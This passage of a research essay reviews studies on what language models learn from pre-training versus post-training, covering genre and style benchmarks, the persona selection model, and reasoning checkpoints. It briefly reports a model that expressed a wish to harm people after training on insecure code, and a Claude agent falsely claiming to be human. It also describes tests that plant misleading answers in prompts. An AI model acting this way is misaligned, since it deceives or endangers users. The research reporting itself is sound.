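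One remedy is to train a model only on text older than chatbots. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the modern web, with the same design and amount of computation. The developers' page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), offers the twin for controlled comparisons. If both base models had A withdraw the claim because of the crack, chatbot text could not be the only source of the pattern.

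*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Books make up more than 99% of its corpus, which also includes 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates and 39 million of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The model roughly resembles the woman who learned the rules of the Commons from transcripts, except that nobody had taught it to answer for anything beforehand.

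Training on old text has its own problems. Some later material got through talkie's filters, and the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. This is a minor fault here, because an editor's introduction from 1950 would spoil a test of forecasting but contains no chatbot text. A bigger worry is that these models may be weak. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine-read scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. TypewriterLM's base version answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 77% for a modern base model with fewer weights. If a model like this handled objections badly, its general weakness might be the cause, so a success would be more informative than a failure.

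Only the base version of talkie is suitable for isolating the effect of pre-training, because its developers used one Claude model to judge its answers during post-training and another to hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built their training answers from words in old documents. One version of TypewriterLM learned to follow instructions from just 1,000 single exchanges. Single exchanges don't include a user correcting the answer, so it would be worth testing how this model responds to correction.

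### Norms that no corpus contains

Researchers can also test a model on norms they have made up. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used 48 "silly norms", arbitrary rules that a group enforces anyway, as people do with dress codes. One rule was to write "prablix" in place of "answer", and another was to include a dagger symbol. Nobody writes "prablix" on the web, so a model that starts using it must have picked it up from the group.

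The group was two copies of GPT-5-nano that had been given the norm. A newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, had not been given it. All three debated difficult multiple-choice questions. When the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. When it broke the norm, they replied only "No response."

Given only a record of the last ten debates, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. They then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages before sending them. Its simplest version edited each message to resemble the group's earlier ones. More elaborate versions first guessed the rule, compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or modelled what the other speakers believed. The simplest version did best, following the norm about 61% of the time in the researchers'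 analysis by type of norm. But performance was erratic. With one underlying model, it followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time and a rule to begin with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

Next, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. For example, the group's norm might be to include a smiley face, and one member might also write in lower case. Newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best copied the most. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective, and their accuracy and norm-following fell steeply.

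This failure is revealing because people respond differently to departures from a norm than to departures from a habit. Here the only sign of that difference was "No response", and the models made little use of it. They treated a regularity in the group's behaviour as a rule, the mistake Brandom calls regularism.

The study doesn't settle the question about pre-training. It tested post-trained models, and some of its norms, such as beginning with "Great question!", were hardly new to them. Silence also gives much less information about what went wrong than an objection such as "you said a minute ago that it was safe". A model that can't work out an unexplained new rule may still have learned an old one from the many written arguments in its training data.

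### The persona selection model

The best-developed hypothesis for these methods to test is the persona selection model, from Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They propose that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because good predictions about a forum quarrel or a novel depend on the beliefs, goals and manners of the people in it. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a chatbot that withdraws a claim is using a pattern the base model could already produce for a conscientious character.

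The idea has several forerunners. In 2022 Jacob Andreas argued that language models can infer what sort of agent wrote a text and continue it accordingly. The same year, a writer known as janus described base models as simulators and distinguished the simulator from the characters it produces. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. Their example was a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, so it had never settled on one.

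Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if post-training selects a character, because someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program would probably behave badly in other ways too. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect went away. Chatbots also sometimes write as if they were human. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and another Claude model, running a vending business, claimed to be wearing a navy blazer.

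Other evidence comes from the models' internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted a direction associated with the Assistant from two post-trained models and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models' text shifted towards helpful human characters, which suggests that post-training built on these characters and added the idea of being an AI. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports detecting emotion in the internal activity of both base and post-trained models.

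Much of this evidence was available before Marks and colleagues set out their persona model, so it is a weaker test of the model than a successful prediction would be. They also say they don't know how complete their account is. Representations that survive from pre-training may be the easiest to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some internal features, under 1% in one study, appear only after post-training, and some of these relate to how a model responds to false information, which is close to the norms of argument. Marks and colleagues also cite small models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during later training, and they expect that much more post-training could make the persona model less accurate.

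For their most awkward result, they wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a poisoning task if it came up tails, and they ended the text just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same bias in most of the post-trained cases it examined, and concluded that the Assistant is more than one character among others.

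### Which stage taught the model to back down?

Leighton agrees with Marks and colleagues that pre-training teaches models a good deal, including how conversations usually go. But Leighton thinks human ratings taught models to accept correction, whereas the persona selection model suggests that the ratings mostly made an existing pattern more common.

To decide between them, we need to separate how often a model backs down from how well it distinguishes good objections from bad ones. Suppose we give the bridge conversation to several models. In one version B reports a crack in the main girder, and in the other a crack in the toll booth window. The table gives invented results. The last column compares the odds of a withdrawal in the two versions. The odds are the chance that A withdraws divided by the chance that A doesn't.

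| Model | A withdraws: girder | A withdraws: window | Odds for girder ÷ odds for window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Base model Q | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Assistant R | 90% | 60% | 6 |
| Assistant S | 90% | 10% | 81 |

If developers started with P and ended with R, post-training made the model more agreeable but no more discerning, which would favour the persona selection model. If they started with Q and ended with S, Leighton would be right. A change from P to S would mean that both stages contributed. R and S both back down 90% of the time after the girder report, so someone who saw only that behaviour could not tell these histories apart.

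A base model asked to continue a forum quarrel may make a speaker stubborn because many people on forums are stubborn. Before concluding that the model can't tell a good objection from a bad one, researchers should also present the conversation as an engineers' meeting and as a public inquiry. They should give the base model and the further-trained model the same text, as Shapira and colleagues did in their controls.

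Another test is to train a base model to admit mistakes in arithmetic and nothing else. If this selects a conscientious character, the model should also get better at dropping indefensible claims about bridges, and perhaps become more willing to ask other speakers for their reasons. If it only strengthens a habit of apologising, the model may apologise about bridges too, but it should do so as readily after an irrelevant objection about the toll booth window as after a relevant one about a girder.

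Outsiders can run these tests only on models whose developers release the base version. All 120 pairs in the study by Shapira and colleagues included a released base model. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep their base models private, and Anthropic's own staff tried the coin flip on the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

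## Testing whether a model recognises genres and speaker roles

Knowing how to give reasons includes knowing what sort of occasion it is and who is speaking. A barrister can argue in court that a man should be acquitted because the only eyewitness has poor eyesight, but not because he was kind to the barrister's children. She could appropriately mention that kindness at his funeral. Speakers also have different roles, so in court the barrister may question the eyewitness, but the eyewitness may not question her.

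Researchers can test whether a model recognises genres by giving it the start of a text and checking whether it continues in the same genre, or by asking it to sort texts by genre. They can also put the same sentence in different discourse roles, such as a reference and an example, and check whether the model treats it differently.

### What a corpus records about speakers

Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, gives a reason to expect pre-training to teach models about genres and speaker roles. He proposes calling large language models "large discourse models" because he regards the training corpus as discourse, a term he takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault. Discourse includes the social rules about what people can say, who can say it and under what conditions. He argues that critics who call the models parrots think of the corpus as language, meaning words and grammar cut off from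 whatever the words are about.

According to Lakel, a document carries traces of the world its writer lived in, of the writer's mind and body, and of the rules for that kind of document. A model has only the documents, so it can learn the rules directly but learns about the world and about minds only through what people wrote. For example, a model can learn from trial transcripts that witnesses don't cross-examine barristers. The rule need not be stated, because page after page shows barristers asking and witnesses answering, and judges occasionally reprimand witnesses who try to do otherwise.

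This is a good argument that the information is in the corpus, though some genres are better represented than others, since court rulings are routinely published and eulogies rarely are. It is a weaker argument that any particular model has learned the rules. Lakel cites experiments in which the deeper layers of neural networks carried information about coherence and rhetorical structure, and he infers that those layers "necessarily encode" genre conventions and speakers' positions as well. But a network could encode a contrast between two paragraphs without encoding whether they come from a ruling or a eulogy. Lakel calls for tests of how well models reproduce genres and maintain a speaker's position, but leaves the detailed measures to later work.

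### How linguists measure style

Testing whether a model has continued a text in its genre requires a measure of genre. Linguists usually measure register, the variety of language that goes with a situation, by finding which linguistic features tend to occur together. The standard method comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and grouped them using a statistical technique called factor analysis. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts. Biber interpreted their group as a measure of how narrative a text is.

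He found six such dimensions. The first runs from involved language, which often uses "you", the present tense and verbs such as "believe", to densely informational language. The second is the narrative one. The third runs from words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "over there", to explicit descriptions, such as "the girder on the north side". The other three concern open persuasion, abstractness, and how far a text reads as if its speaker was composing it on the spot. To score a text on a dimension, software counts the relevant features, compares each count with the average for a reference collection, then weights the results by feature and adds them up.

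These scores don't measure whether the reasons in a text are good. A ruling that acquits a man because he was kind to the barrister's children could have exactly the same style as a sound ruling. A model that gets the style wrong has probably missed something about the genre, but one that gets it right may still justify a court ruling with a reason that belongs in a eulogy.

### Continuing a text

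In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used Biber's dimensions to compare 16 models. For English, they used BE21, a collection of contemporary British writing ranging from newspapers and academic prose to romance and humour. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with what the human author had written next. The resulting corpus, *AI-Brown* (2025), covers 500 texts, each with about 1,500 words of human writing for comparison. They did the same in Czech with Koditex, a collection for which linguists had already identified eight dimensions.

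Human authors also drift in style as they write, so the benchmark measures a model's drift against theirs. For one dimension, let h₁ be the score of the opening that the model received, h₂ the score of the author's continuation, and m the score of the model's continuation. The model's result on that dimension is

b = average of (h₂ − m) ÷ standard error of (h₂ − h₁)

where the standard error reflects how much human texts vary between their two parts. The overall result is the length of the vector of these values, √(b₁² + … + b₆²) for English, and a smaller number means a style closer to the human one.

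In English, the best result came from a base model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Its average shift was about as small as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. Most models made texts more informational and less involved. On the third dimension, most also replaced phrases like "over there" with explicit descriptions. An older base model, davinci-002, did well, particularly on that dimension. This result is useful because Milička and colleagues consider davinci-002 the last model of its family to have learned from text largely free of other models' output.

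But an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a ghost story scores +6 for narrative and a contract scores −6, and a model continues both in the same bland style, which scores 0. The differences are +6 and −6, which average to zero, so the model gets a perfect result on that dimension even though its continuations no longer differ by genre. The benchmark's headline figure is this average shift, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model keeps genres apart.

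Fortunately, Milička and colleagues also plotted the texts one by one. The texts that davinci-002 continued had shifted fairly evenly, with no strong effect of genre. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1, by contrast, gave some quite different texts nearly identical scores on the first and fourth dimensions, much as in the invented example. When the researchers compared two versions of GPT-3.5, the chat version moved fiction a long way from where the text-completion version had put it, but hardly moved newspaper and academic writing. (The completion version had also had some training on human ratings, so this was not a clean comparison of a base model with an assistant.)

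*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) measured variety more directly, by having models continue the same Reddit conversations several times. In every pair of base and post-trained models it tested, the base model's continuations differed more from each other in wording and meaning. That fits the idea that pre-training teaches a model many characters and post-training favours one. More variety isn't always better, though, since a model that wrote at random would also produce varied replies.

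A second set of measurements supports the first. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts, including podcast transcripts, news, fiction, blogs, academic papers and film scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each, asked for 500 more, and counted 66 of Biber's features in the continuations. The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The post-trained versions and GPT-4o, for which no base model was available, wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style whatever the genre. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words look odd in a newspaper, though they are unremarkable in a novel.

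The base models still imitated human writing imperfectly. A simple classifier that added up the features could tell their writing from human writing about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to repeat themselves, and one used the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

Changing a text's style can also change the kind of reason it gives. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns and less argument from personal experience in essays written with language models than in essays people wrote themselves. If a witness's "I saw the crack on Tuesday" becomes "There is evidence of structural deterioration", the new sentence might suit an engineer's report, but readers can no longer tell who is answerable for the claim.

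These comparisons come closer to isolating pre-training than most evidence about chatbots. The base models generally stayed closer to human style than their post-trained counterparts, so they can't have learned to do this from post-training. However, the finding holds only for English. Neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech, and the best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an average shift almost as large as those of the worst models in English. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn genres from text and have seen far less Czech.

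### Copying a style or knowing when to use it

A model could continue a eulogy well without recognising the genre. The first 500 words already contain the short words, past tense and frequent "she" of a eulogy, so the model could pass the test by using them at the same rates. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* and think a model should have to work out the right style from a description of the situation.

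They tested seven post-trained models on five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short fiction and BBC news. Their prompts described the setting, such as the topic of a conversation or the people taking part, without quoting the original text. They then compared whole distributions of the 67 features within each register, so that errors could not cancel out. Every model's texts differed more from the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. Conversation was especially hard for the models to match, and including as many as three human examples in the prompt did not bring any model into the human range.

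This is a stricter test, but it doesn't show what models learn from pre-training alone. Nieth and colleagues left out base models because such models tend not to follow instructions, and post-training may well have caused some of the failures. Researchers could give a base model a similar test by describing the situation in a form that ordinary documents use. A heading such as "Address given at the funeral of Margaret Hale, St Mary's, 4 May 1987" describes the situation without supplying any of the style, so if the model went on to write something like a eulogy, it could not have copied the style from the prompt.

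### Sorting texts by genre

Asking a model to name a genre seems a more direct test. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) defines genre by a text's function, its author's purpose and its form, so a good classifier should detect more than vocabulary. *LLMs Know More Than Words* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used about 45,000 sentences in six languages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. Each sentence came from a novel, a poem or a play, and models had to distinguish between two of these genres at a time.

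The table gives results for BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in missing words. The F1 score for a genre is 1 if the model finds every sentence of that genre and assigns no other sentences to it. Missed sentences and wrong assignments both lower the score. The scores in each pair are listed in the same order as the genres in the first column.

| Genres to tell apart | English | French | Average of six languages |
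|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry / novels | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Poetry / drama | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Novels / drama | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.69 |

BERT did no better than guessing on French poetry and novels, but a related model, RoBERTa, scored 0.78 and 0.82 on the same sentences. Novels and plays were generally the hardest to tell apart. A single sentence such as "Shut the door, Martha" could come from either, so some of these errors would be reasonable.

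Even the near-perfect English scores are weak evidence of what the models learned in pre-training. Shi and colleagues trained each model further on sentences labelled with the correct genre, and all their models were pre-trained, so the results don't show how well this further training would have worked without pre-training. English poetry and novels were also easy to separate by a crude measure, the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, so a classifier could score highly on that pair without picking up much else about poetry.

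Subject matter is another shortcut for identifying genre. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, describe how a classifier can learn to treat "hurricane" and "tax advice" as signs of an FAQ page because many FAQ pages in its training set were about hurricanes or tax. They trained classifiers on texts that avoided a certain topic, then tested them on texts about it. F1 scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than for classifiers trained on texts about that topic.

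The 2024 study found the same weakness in much larger, post-trained models. The researchers gave GPT-4o a few examples from two genres and asked it to sort new texts. It was right 90.4% of the time when the examples shared the new texts' topic, but only 68.8% when they came from other topics; chance was 50%. Telling it to sort by genre raised the lower figure only to 70%, while detailed instructions to ignore the topic and attend to features such as tone, purpose and sentence structure raised it to 76%. GPT-4o could therefore make more use of genre than it did unprompted, but testing it only with same-topic examples would have overstated how well it recognised genre, because much of its sorting was by topic.

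A test can also underestimate a model's grasp of genre. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) compared smaller models trained on labelled texts with large models that had no such training. The smaller models beat most of the large ones at naming genres, a gap the paper attributes partly to labels that follow specific guidelines. A model that doesn't know how the guidelines distinguish "opinion" from "promotion" might still write a very good example of each. For a base model, continuing a text is therefore the better test, provided the researchers vary the topic and don't supply the style.

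### The same sentence in different roles

A reader who recognises discourse roles should rely on "the bridge is safe" in an engineer's report but not in a logic book's example.

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. For each of 500 difficult multiple-choice questions, they picked a wrong option at random and placed a sentence before the question asserting that this option was the answer. They kept the sentence the same but changed the label in front of it, for instance from "Reference:" to "Example:". They then measured the misleading adoption rate, which is the share of the 500 questions on which the model gave the asserted wrong option.

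| Model | Correct with no planted sentence | Adopts planted answer: no label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer 80.2% of the time when the sentence was labelled "Reference:" and 11.4% of the time when it was labelled "Example:". The gap between these figures is the fairest measure of how much the model distinguished the two roles. In another condition the figures were 99.6% and 26.8%, but that prompt ended by telling the model to choose an answer "based on the reference above", so adopting the answer was partly just following instructions. The label "Instruction:" has a similar problem, because a model may read "Instruction: The answer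 is (B)" as an order to write B.

Compared with the column without a label, calling the sentence a reference raised GPT-5.5's adoption rate by only about 8 points, while calling it an example lowered the rate by 61. The model mostly relied on a bare assertion, as people often do when nobody has given them grounds to question it, and the word "Example" largely removed that reliance. Even with that label, GPT-5.5 chose the planted option more often than its ordinary mistakes would predict, which is less than 2% of the time if they were spread evenly over the nine wrong options.

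The effect of labelling a planted answer depends on the task. When GPT-5.5 had to work out an arithmetic problem, a misleading earlier solution did not affect its answers. When it had to reply in a short phrase instead of choosing a letter, the label still made a difference. The model adopted 76% of the planted answers labelled as references and 5.2% of those labelled as examples.

All four models had been through post-training, so we can't tell from these results what pre-training contributed. Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5 gave to the planted option and the correct one just before it answered. The probabilities favoured the planted option with "Reference:" and the correct one with "Example:". This comparison doesn't require a model to hold a conversation, so researchers could run it on the base version of Qwen2.5 to see how much of the difference was there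 before post-training.

### When a surface cue is enough

A model may pass the label test without recognising speaker roles. Llama-3-8B-Instruct adopted the planted answer most often, 88.4% of the time, when the label was "Zorple:", a nonsense word Zhu and colleagues made up. People don't use that word to vouch for a claim. For that model, at least, a high adoption rate after a label such as "Note:" is therefore poor evidence that it understood what a note is.

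The low rate for "Example:" could also be a reaction to the word itself. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out by nesting labels. GPT-5.5 adopted 28.2% of the planted answers when a reference appeared inside an example, and 26.2% when an example appeared inside a reference. They take this as a sign that the model follows how one frame limits another, rather than just reacting to a keyword. But "Example" appears in both arrangements, so a habit of distrusting anything near that word would also lower both rates. Their tests with other labels are better evidence, because several ways of marking a sentence as an illustration all reduced adoption. Even so, a model could have learned a list of such labels.

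A harder test would use texts in which the word "example" is a misleading cue to whether the writer is asserting a sentence. In "The county looks after its bridges. For example, the one at Mill Lane is safe," the writer uses the word but is still committed to the claim about Mill Lane. A grammar book that reads "Here the adjective follows the verb: *The bridge at Mill Lane is safe*" doesn't use the word, yet nobody has vouched for the bridge. Suppose a base model had to continue each text with a reader's letter of complaint about a crack at Mill Lane. The letter should hold the county's writer responsible for the claim, but not the grammarian. A model that relied on the word "example" would get both cases wrong.

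### Recognising a role and occupying one

Someone who can write convincing lines for both a barrister and a witness recognises the two roles, but writing the lines doesn't put them in either role. A witness takes an oath and can face prosecution for perjury. A base model that writes both parts is at most in the position of the woman who knew the rules of the Commons from transcripts but did not yet have a seat there.

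Lakel's proposal shows how easily reproducing a speaker's position can be confused with being a speaker. His argument about the corpus concerns the positions a model can reproduce, but he also wants public tests that would "situate the agent as speaker". His criteria include keeping a stable position when challenged and having a traceable version history that lets people audit the system and assign responsibility. These would be sensible requirements for a system that people rely on, but a version history mainly helps people decide whom to hold responsible, and that may be the developer. Lakel deliberately sets aside whether such systems really understand. It is a further question whether playing a speaker well enough makes a system a speaker.

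Training a model to act as an assistant can make it worse at recognising other speaker roles. When Milička and colleagues gave models the opening of a text, the base models continued it, but the post-trained models tended to summarise it, evaluate it or answer questions that appeared in it. The researchers had to add an instruction to continue "in the same manner and style". A chatbot that answers a character's question in a novel has mistaken a line of fiction for a request, and the base models did not make this mistake about discourse roles.

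## Testing whether a model gives reasons

Suppose A says a bridge is safe and B asks why. A may give no reason ("you worry too much") or an irrelevant one, such as that the bridge is green. A may also cite the bridge's March inspection, which is a good reason, but have called the bridge safe only because the mayor wants to open it tomorrow. A test of reason-giving therefore has to check separately whether the model gives a reason when one is due, whether that reason supports the claim, and whether it played any part in producing the claim.

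The question of what produced the claim applies only when the model made the claim. If a researcher writes "the bridge is safe" for A and a base model supplies the reason, that reason can't have produced the claim.

### Asking a base model "why?"

A base model may not answer a question, but researchers can measure the probability it assigns to each possible reply. Suppose that in a transcript, A says a bridge is safe and B asks, "Why do you say so?" Researchers can compare the model's probabilities for a relevant reason ("It passed its inspection in March"), an irrelevant one ("It got new paint in March") and a change of subject ("Did you see the match last night?"). The replies should be about the same length, because every extra token lowers a reply's probability.

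That comparison isn't enough, because people may write about inspections more often than about paint. The table adds two control conversations. In one, B asks a question that doesn't call for a reason. In the other, A's claim is about the bridge's looks, so the paint becomes the relevant reason. All the figures are invented.

| A's reply | Claim: it is safe. B: "Why do you say so?" | Claim: it is safe. B: "What else do you know about it?" | Claim: it looks smart. B: "Why do you say so?" |
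|---|---|---|---|
| "It passed its inspection in March" | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| "It got new paint in March" | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| "Did you see the match last night?" | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Log-odds of inspection against paint | 3.0 | 0.7 | −2.3 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. In the first conversation they are log(0.0040 ÷ 0.0002) = log 20, or about 3.0. After the neutral question, the inspection is twice as likely as the paint, which gives 0.7. The difference of 2.3 is the logarithm of ten, so asking "why" made the inspection ten times as likely relative to the paint. The sign flips when the claim is about looks, which would not happen if the model merely associated bridges with inspections.

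The change of subject helps to show whether the model treats a reason as called for. Here the reply about the inspection is 100 times as likely as the one about the football after "why?", but only 25 times as likely after the neutral question.

A model could still pass by associating "smart" with "paint", so a harder version would use replies with nearly the same words, such as "It passed its inspection in March" and "It missed its inspection in March". The researcher should also try several phrasings of each reason and several genres, since the most likely reply in a forum argument may be "Because I said so".

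### Corrections during pre-training

Most research on reasoning before post-training concerns mathematics and code, where good steps are easy to tell from bad ones. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They took mathematics, code, logic and trivia problems from six datasets, and wrote or generated solutions containing a mistake that led to a wrong answer. They added "Wait," to each solution and let each checkpoint continue. In a second experiment, they gave each checkpoint its own wrong solutions.

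Models recovered from at least one planted mistake in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, and from at least one of their own mistakes in 154. A single recovery is weak evidence, since the datasets of planted mistakes contained between about 600 and 9,000 problems each. The trend is more informative. Accuracy on planted mistakes rose with the logarithm of the computation spent on pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76. When the mistakes were their own, models with more pre-training more often admitted that something was wrong, but more pre-training was less consistently associated with right answers.

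Some of the continuations gave reasons. One checkpoint wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow!" Another, trained on only 38 billion tokens, wrote, "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number." In Brandom's terms, the second checkpoint had written down an incompatibility between the answer and the problem, which was presumably about things that don't come in fractions.

The word "Wait," strongly suggests a mistake. Without it, later checkpoints still reached more right answers than earlier ones, but mostly without mentioning any error. The study also counted every right answer as a kind of reflection, even though a model might have ignored the faulty solution it was given and started again. Because every solution the models were given was wrong, the study doesn't show how often a checkpoint would find fault with a correct one. Putting "Wait," after correct solutions would test this.

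Base models rarely correct themselves unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of cases when pre-trained models worked on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

Developers have since made "thinking models", which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own solutions when they reach the right answer. Others use distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines what nine of these models had that their base models lacked.

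The researchers first used patterns in each thinking model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another route. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushed it towards writing that sort of step. Then, as the base model worked on problems, the researchers intervened wherever the two models predicted different next tokens. They used the thinking model's activity to decide which kind of step should come next, and pushed the base model towards it.

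On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, one base model with 32 billion weights got 69.5% right alone and 95.5% with the pushes. The corresponding thinking model got 97.2%. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model, although it pushed only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Across four distilled models, it recovered about 11%. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random for two of the reinforcement learning models, recovery fell to between 20 and 28%. Pushes in random directions made the base models do worse than they did alone.

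Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it could already take, while distillation teaches new steps. If so, pre-training teaches a model many of these steps but does less to make it use them when it should. This would also explain why the checkpoints corrected themselves after "Wait," but base models rarely do so unprompted.

This evidence is limited because the researchers found the directions by training them to reproduce the thinking model's tokens, so some of the skill may have come from the directions rather than the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a simpler direction for backtracking from a base model and another from its reasoning version. The two were similar, at about 0.74 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but adding either one made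 only the reasoning model backtrack. The shared direction may represent something more general, perhaps uncertainty, that later training connects to backtracking.

### Which documents teach a model to reason

If a base model gives a good reason, it may have learned how to support claims of that kind, or it may be repeating a reason from its corpus. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more. They calculated this for 5 million pre-training documents, two models and 80 questions per model. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4)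 × 7 step by step.

The answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although the sample contained answers to many of the intermediate steps. A document that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence its answers to the others, even when the numbers were different. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope or included code that did it. The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure from many worked examples.

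Ruis and colleagues computed how much pre-training documents influenced models' answers, but the answers came from versions of the models that had also been through instruction training. The researchers assumed that this later stage made no difference to the calculation. They also sampled only part of the corpus, so they could have missed rare but highly influential documents. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, supplied ten times as many of the most influential documents as chance would predict. People on those sites ask each other for reasons, but they also post a lot of code, and the researchers didn't separate the influence of one from that of the other.

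Outside mathematics, the evidence is thinner. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in OLMo-2-32B's moral reasoning with the model's training data, and found that 96.4% of the matching documents for English answers came from pre-training. This is limited evidence that pre-training shaped the answers, because pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's training text and a matching phrase need not have influenced the answer.

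### Wording that outruns its support

A reason supports claims only up to a certain strength. An inspection in March entitles A to say that the bridge should be fine, but probably not that it is safe beyond all doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls a mismatch between how strongly a claim is worded and how well it is supported "epistemic-rhetorical miscalibration" and proposes a way to measure it. He connects the measure to Brandom's account by saying that someone who overstates a claim invites others to reason from it as though the speaker were entitled to it.

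The method counts three things per sentence. Rhetorical devices, r, include lists of three and rhetorical questions. Genuine markers, g, indicate how strong the evidence is, as "may" and "some studies suggest" do. "Performed hesitancy", p, consists of phrases that sound cautious without identifying what is uncertain. The divergence score is

D = r × p ÷ (g + 1)

Bakhshi applied this to 225 argumentative texts in English, 75 from each group in the table. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

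| Average | Human experts | Human non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Lists of three per text | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

The models differed from people mainly in their empty caution. They used more genuine markers than the non-experts, but also showed twice as much performed hesitancy as either group of people. They ended 24% of their texts with an open question, compared with under 3% for the experts.

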